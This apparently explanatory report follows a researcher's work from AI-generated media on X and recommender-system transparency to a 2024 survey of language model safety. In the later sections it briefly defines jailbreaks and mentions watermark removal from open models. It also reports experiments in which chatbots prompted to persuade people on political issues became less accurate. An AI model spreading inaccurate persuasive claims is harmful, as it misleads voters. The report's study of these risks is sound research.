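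The choice of search words was a serious limitation. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) gathered more than 150,000 pairs of notes and posts, up to January 2026, and classified them with both keywords and an AI model. About 40% of the notes on AI-generated images did not explicitly refer to AI generation. A note might only say that a building in the picture does not exist. Checking posts by hand to remove false matches cannot recover posts the search missed.

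This helps to explain why estimates differ so much. Drolsbach and Pröllochs used a language model to read every note and classified 5.06% of their posts as AI-generated, about 25 times the level at which Corsi's series settled. Their period was longer and they used only notes that other users had rated helpful, so growth explains at most part of the difference. Their labels were also noisy. Human assistants saw AI-generated content in 75% of the posts the model had labelled AI-generated and in 22% of the rest.

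Corsi and colleagues did not collect ordinary misleading posts for comparison, so they could not tell whether AI-generated ones spread further. The later studies indicate that they do. Drolsbach and Pröllochs found that AI-generated posts got about 10% more impressions and 34% more likes than other misleading posts, after adjusting for followers, type of media and other factors. They also wrote that AI-generated posts tend to come from smaller accounts, but the averages they report are 950,660 followers for AI-generated posts and 585,671 for the rest. Both could be true if a few very large accounts pull up the average.

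Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among the most popular 1% of noted image posts as among noted image posts in general. For videos, the figure was 1.25. They also found that AI-generated media rose steadily, with jumps around the release of new generators, like the Midjourney spike of 2023. But real pictures and videos with false captions, such as footage of an old war presented as a current one, were far more common, making up 60.2% of the noted images and 75.6% of the noted videos.

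AI-generated images received their first note after a median of 11.7 hours, compared with 9.4 hours for miscaptioned ones, although users agreed on the notes slightly more often. Automatic detection could in principle catch the posts that nobody flags, but Chrysidis and colleagues tested six systems on images from X and the best was right only about 70% of the time. All six got worse at recognising AI-generated images between 2023 and 2025. One specialised detector caught 75% of them in early 2023 and 39% in late 2025.

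## How did the work extend to AI governance and the safety of language models?

Corsi's first policy argument about AI, in May 2023, was about the software that ranks social media posts. Corsi worked on AI-generated media later that year, and in 2024 advised on a large survey of safety problems in language models.

### From recommender systems to language models

Corsi's early University of Cambridge profile at CSaP focuses on community-based moderation and doesn't mention language models. In May 2023 he posted a preprint of the Twitter study, in which he called recommender systems arguably the most prevalent use of AI in the world and pointed to an "evident absence of regulation".

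Language models first appear in Corsi's work as a research tool. Corsi had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, sort websites into five political categories to find out whether unreliable sources on the left or the right gained more views. In the journal version, Corsi compared the model's labels for the 20 most common sites with a rating organisation's, and the labels agreed on left or right in 95% of cases. This check was limited, because GPT-4 had labelled 5,596 sites as political and probably had less information about the obscure ones.

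Corsi first took generative AI as his main subject in September 2023, with the talk to nuclear regulators. That December, he and his colleagues submitted their study of AI-generated media on X. They wrote that researchers had long treated synthetic media as a largely unrealised danger, and that recent breakthroughs threatened to make it more immediate. That is a reason to study synthetic media, but Corsi gives no reason in his papers for moving on from recommender systems.

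In April 2024 Corsi, Anwar, Saparov and 39 others published *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a survey of open problems. An undated University of Cambridge profile describes Corsi's research as ranging from recommender systems to large language models. Corsi's latest documented publication is the December 2024 paper on how AI affects the balance between attack and defence, so it is unclear what Corsi has worked on since.

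### Why publishing code is not enough

In 2023 Twitter published parts of its recommendation code. Corsi argued that this did not let outsiders test the system, because they could not replicate its central part, a neural network called the "heavy ranker" that predicts which tweets to recommend. The network's behaviour depends on numbers set during training on data about what users did, so the code alone shows how the program is built but not which posts it will favour.

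Corsi therefore treats transparency as a minimum and asks that full replication be possible, so that outsiders can audit and stress-test a recommender system. With a working copy, for example, an auditor could compare the scores of two posts that are identical except that one links to Reuters and the other to an unreliable site. View counts from the live platform don't allow such a clean comparison.

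Ranking software is a trade secret, which is an obvious objection to sharing it. A full copy would help competitors, and spammers could practise on it until they found what the system promotes. Corsi concedes that these systems are "proprietary, high-value assets" and replies that oversight is vital because they shape public debate. That is a good reason for society to want access, but it doesn't explain how a company could grant it safely.

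Privacy may be the harder problem, and Corsi does not discuss it. A faithful copy would need records of what millions of people follow, like and read. Approved auditors could instead run their tests on the company's own computers. This would protect users better than a public release, but the auditors would have to trust that the company had given them the real system.

Outsiders can also learn a lot without a copy, as Gauthier and colleagues did with their randomised experiment on X. Such an experiment measures how a feed affects people, but it doesn't identify which part of the system causes the effect. Outside research also depends on what a company allows. Twitter restricted access to the data soon after Corsi's study, so even that study is hard to repeat.

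The phrase "evident absence of regulation" was already out of date when the journal article appeared in 2024. The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms, including X, since August 2023, and is still in force in 2026. It requires them to assess the risks of their recommender systems, offer a feed that is not based on profiling, and give approved researchers access to data, but it does not require them to provide a working copy.

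Britain has been slower. In a July 2025 statement on the riots that followed the Southport attacks of July 2024, a parliamentary committee said that "opaque recommendation algorithms" had amplified hateful and misleading posts, and that many parts of the Online Safety Act 2023 were not fully in force at the time (Parallel Parliament, *Social Media*, 2025).

Corsi also suggested "bridging-based" recommender systems, which would try to connect people who hold different views and show them high-quality information, whereas most current systems mainly maximise engagement. Corsi admitted that balancing these aims is difficult. One difficulty is that agreement across political lines is not the same as accuracy. A sound but unwelcome finding about climate change might please only one side, so a system that rewarded agreement alone would show it to fewer people.

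### Labels instead of bans

Corsi and colleagues argued that banning AI-generated media outright might be excessive, because much of what they found on X was satire. They preferred rules requiring people to disclose where content came from, marks that software can read, and wider use of detection tools. They would consider restricting its use for political manipulation, sexually explicit material and other malicious purposes.

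The case against a general ban is sound, because most of the posts in the study were not political and a ban would have removed those too. Targeted restrictions are harder to define. One of the most viewed political videos in the study showed Donald Trump firing Anthony Fauci, a senior American health official. Someone may post such a video as a joke, while some viewers take it for news.

Corsi and colleagues also called AI a "threat multiplier", as Corsi had in the nuclear talks. But they did not expect more and better fakes to lead automatically to a "misinformation nightmare", because the damage also depends on how much people want false content, how well they resist it and how platforms spread it. They considered wars and elections especially vulnerable.

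The researchers worried about trust as well as deception. They thought that people who see many fakes, even harmless ones, may stop believing real pictures. This slightly weakens their argument from satire, because a funny fake could do some harm too. It also strengthens the case for labels, which let people enjoy the joke without wondering what else is fake.

The main weakness of such marks is that people can remove them. A watermark is a hidden pattern in AI-generated content that software can detect. Companies can watermark everything their own services produce, but anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computer. Anwar and colleagues point out that users might easily modify such a model to stop it adding the watermark. Only honest users would then label their images, and if people got used to labels, they might trust an unlabelled fake more.

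Corsi and colleagues did not answer this objection directly. They discussed the related problem that new models evade detection, and proposed relying on human judgement of the kind that Community Notes provides. They also recommended portals where users could report or dispute AI-generated content, especially if governments make labels or filters compulsory. Volunteers can catch fakes that carry no mark, but often only hours after a post appears.

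Labels do nothing about harms that don't depend on deception. Anwar and colleagues note that a fake sexual image can hurt the person it depicts even if everyone knows it is fake, which supports the exception for explicit material. But they doubt that laws against harmful uses will deter skilled and determined offenders, who can hide their identities.

The law has moved in the direction Corsi and colleagues favoured, although not everywhere. The European Union's AI Act, one of their examples, requires companies to put machine-readable marks on synthetic content and users to disclose deepfakes. The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2026 as the starting date for these requirements, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed more time for generators already on the market. President Trump revoked another of their examples, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, in January 2025.

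### The survey of language model safety

The survey, whose lead author is Usman Anwar of Cambridge, appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in September 2024. Corsi is one of 16 authors listed in an "advisory role", a group that includes Ó hÉigeartaigh and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Another 14 are listed as major contributors. The survey includes a section on misinformation, Corsi's field, but it does not identify who wrote each section, so its views are not necessarily Corsi's.

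The survey sets out 18 challenges in three groups. Seven concern the science of language models, such as how they learn a new task from examples in a prompt. Six concern the methods developers use to build and release models, including defences against "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The other five concern society and cover values, misuse, trustworthiness, economic effects and governance. The survey draws 214 research questions from these challenges, each roughly the size of a graduate thesis, and the authors hoped newcomers would take them up.

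Anwar and colleagues call a system aligned when it is "trying" to behave as some human intends, and for simplicity they take that human to be the developer. An aligned model may therefore still fail because it isn't capable enough, or may do something terrible because its developer intended it. For example, a model that a government built to spread propaganda would be aligned in this sense if it did so faithfully.

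Safety is separate from alignment, and a system is safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harm. This definition excludes deliberate harm, which is awkward for a survey with a chapter on misuse, and it means that neither term covers the propaganda model. The survey's third term, assurance, means any evidence that a system is safe or aligned, such as test results or an explanation of how it works.

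Anwar and colleagues left out recommender systems and called for similar surveys of them and of other kinds of AI. They concentrated on imminent and relatively undisputed problems and avoided speculative dangers. Of the 18 challenges, 13 are purely technical, so much of the survey is far from Corsi's earlier work.

### Later research on the survey's questions

Questions about misuse include how language models could enlarge misinformation campaigns and how much expertise that would take. By 2024, studies had found that models could write deceptive text about as persuasively as people could, and more cheaply. Anwar and colleagues were particularly worried about messages tailored to each reader.

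In three experiments for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and nine co-authors (2025) had 76,977 people discuss political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Tailoring arguments to each person affected persuasion less than how developers had trained and prompted the models. According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), arguments containing a lot of information were the most convincing. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

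This suggests that even campaigns that don't mean to deceive could spread false claims by choosing the most persuasive chatbot. The effect may be smaller outside the laboratory, where voters can end the chat whenever they like.

Bocconi University reports research in which fairly small open models were about as persuasive as the leading models and human writers. Users can also remove watermarks from these open models. A campaign may therefore not need the best AI or its developer's cooperation.

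Another question is how platforms can combat misinformation and whether language models could help. Anwar and colleagues described community-based fact-checking as a successful approach, and suggested that models could explain why a claim is false and find sources. *Scaling human judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) developed a similar idea for X, in which both people and language models would write notes, but only people would decide which ones are helpful enough to show. Three of the paper's researchers work on Community Notes at X.

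The proposal would keep the human judgement that Corsi and colleagues wanted and should make notes faster to write. But writing is only part of the delay, because a note must still win support from people across political lines. Large numbers of machine-written notes could even lengthen the delay if too few people were rating them.

One governance question is whether researchers can build tools to measure, detect and counteract technology companies' influence on public opinion. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues shows that outsiders can measure such influence, but counteracting it may be harder, since switching the algorithm off did not undo it. Anwar and colleagues warn that how a model answers political questions can also influence opinion. Private conversations with chatbots are also harder for outsiders to study than public posts.

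The survey also discusses limiting access to the chips that AI developers need, which Corsi had recommended to nuclear regulators. Anwar and colleagues consider control of computing power one of the most promising ways for governments to influence the pace of AI development, partly because compliance may be easier to check than under other rules. But they note that developers could evade the controls by spreading training across many ordinary computers or disguising what their computations are for. Strict controls could also threaten privacy and concentrate power among those who run them.
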